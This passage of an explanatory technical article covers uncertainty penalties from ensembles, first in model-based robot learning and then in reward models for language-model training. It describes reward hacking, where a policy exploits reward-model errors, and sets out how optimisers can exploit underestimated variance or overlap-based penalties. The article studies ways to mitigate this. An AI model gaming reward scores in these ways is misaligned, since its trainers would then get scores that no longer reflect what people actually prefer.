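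Over 100 steps, the disagreement ranked the errors well (+0.90), and better than the number of forecast steps did, but it was far too small, even when each member ran on its own predictions. It was already too small one step ahead, before any errors had accumulated. Coverage there was 16%, and σ would have had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%. At 100 steps, σ would have had to be 31 times larger.

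A single weight λ can correct for a constant factor in the penalty, but not for one that grows from 6.6 to 31 over 100 steps. How much this matters depends on what the penalty is for. Singh reads MOPO's penalty as a bound on the error of a single step from the policy's current state, and on that reading the growth isn't a failure.

The members disagree too little partly because they share most of their layers. In each member, 89% of the parameters are identical to those of the others. On robot episodes held out from training, five-member ensembles of this kind covered 42% of outcomes at 100 steps, with each member run separately. Ensembles of three fully independent networks covered 48%. The independent networks also had more parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

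This is one researcher's work, based on only ten 20-second recordings of one robot. The released files don't show which data trained the released model, so the +0.90 may come from episodes the model was trained on. Singh didn't train a policy, so the correlation describes recorded motion, not the states that a policy would reach by maximising the penalised reward. In the HalfCheetah test, that difference lowered the rank correlation from about 0.8 to 0.6.

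### Reward models

Developers of language models use a similar arrangement. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring the first answer is

sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The score is a real number, so this is a regression network, although it is trained on comparisons rather than measured values. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. A second term in the objective, weighted by a coefficient β, penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

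*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the standard demonstration of what can go wrong, by Gao and colleagues in 2023. They optimised answers against one reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for human judgment. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell as the optimisation continued, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues proposed training several reward models and combining their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, more cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when some of the human comparisons were wrong.

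Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in the final fine-tuning. But some faults remained even in the better ensembles, because every member made similar errors.

Errors shared between models limit how much averaging helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates, suppose half of each model's error variance is common to all models. A single model overrates the winning candidate by 3.2 on average. Averaging five models reduces this to 2.5, and averaging infinitely many would still leave 2.3. If the errors were fully independent, five models would reduce it to about 1.4. A disagreement penalty doesn't help with the shared error, because that error doesn't make the models' predictions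 differ.

### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste's rules from one formula. Treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with some distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may shift p towards low rewards but pays a cost for each shift, with the same coefficient β. The reward that remains in the worst case is

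r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

For very large β this is the average, and for very small β it is the minimum. If p is Gaussian, it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so the theory determines the weight of the variance penalty.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 points and two give it 0. The average is 8. With β = 10, the exact formula gives 7.0 and the variance penalty gives 7.1. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 1.6, but the variance penalty gives −0.9, lower than any model's score. The variance penalty is a shortcut that assumes Gaussian scores, and it is too harsh here because the scores form two separate groups.

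Hahami and colleagues give a derivation, not a training experiment, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if σ² reflects epistemic uncertainty. They also note that a variance estimated from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. If the scores of five models are normally distributed, the estimated variance is less than a tenth of the true variance for about 1 answer in 57. An optimiser searching through thousands of answers would find many of these underestimates and can exploit them.

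In a numerical example in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a policy that ignores the variance of its reward estimates has a 39% chance of ending up worse than the policy it started from. Taking the variance into account cuts this to 0.15%. A reduction that large requires variance estimates much better than those from five scores.

### Reward models with a variance head

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, add a head that outputs a mean and a log standard deviation for ratings such as helpfulness and coherence. They trained one version with the likelihood loss and another with squared error on a sampled rating. On a benchmark of answer pairs, the squared-error version picked the preferred answer more often (92.9% against 91.7% with one starting model, and 89.9% against 87.6% with another). But squared error on a sampled rating is lowest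 at σ = 0, as in the robot simulator's code, so the more accurate version's σ is not a trustworthy estimate of how much human ratings vary.

They train three such models and measure uncertainty as either the largest difference between the models' scores or, as in MOPO, the largest predicted variance. They report that training a language model only on answers with low uncertainty gave clearly better results than training it on all the answers.

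Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested the effect on over-optimisation more directly. Their reward model also outputs μ and σ, and it learns both from ordinary comparisons by averaging the sigmoid over the two predicted Gaussians. When a language model trained against a standard reward model, its win rate against a reference peaked near step 600 and then declined. With a penalty from the new model, the win rate peaked later and higher, but it still declined eventually.

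Sun and colleagues based the penalty on the average overlap between an answer's predicted Gaussian and those of other recent answers. They didn't use σ alone because they found that a high σ means little without knowing how far apart the scores are. The average overlap was higher on unfamiliar material such as mathematics, law and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, while the disagreement among five standard reward models was about the same across all the material.

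An optimiser can exploit the overlap, however. Suppose recent answers all have a mean score of 0 and every σ is 1. The overlap is 1 for another answer at 0, 0.61 for an answer at 2, and 0.01 for an answer at 6. An answer with an absurdly high score therefore gets almost no penalty unless its σ rises too. The penalty returns once many recent answers have similarly high scores, but by then the language model may have learned to produce them.

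*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) addresses a related problem in GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to one prompt by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. If seven answers score 1 and an eighth wrongly scores 9, the eighth gets a training signal of +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. The paper proposes reducing the influence of scores with wide conformal intervals. But the coverage guarantee for those intervals requires exchangeable data, and the paper notes that a language model in training inevitably writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

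Comparisons of these methods are still at an early stage. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates several of them under the same conditions and finds that the best one varies from case to case. It leaves out reinforcement learning by design, so none of the answers in its tests come from a language model trained to get high scores.
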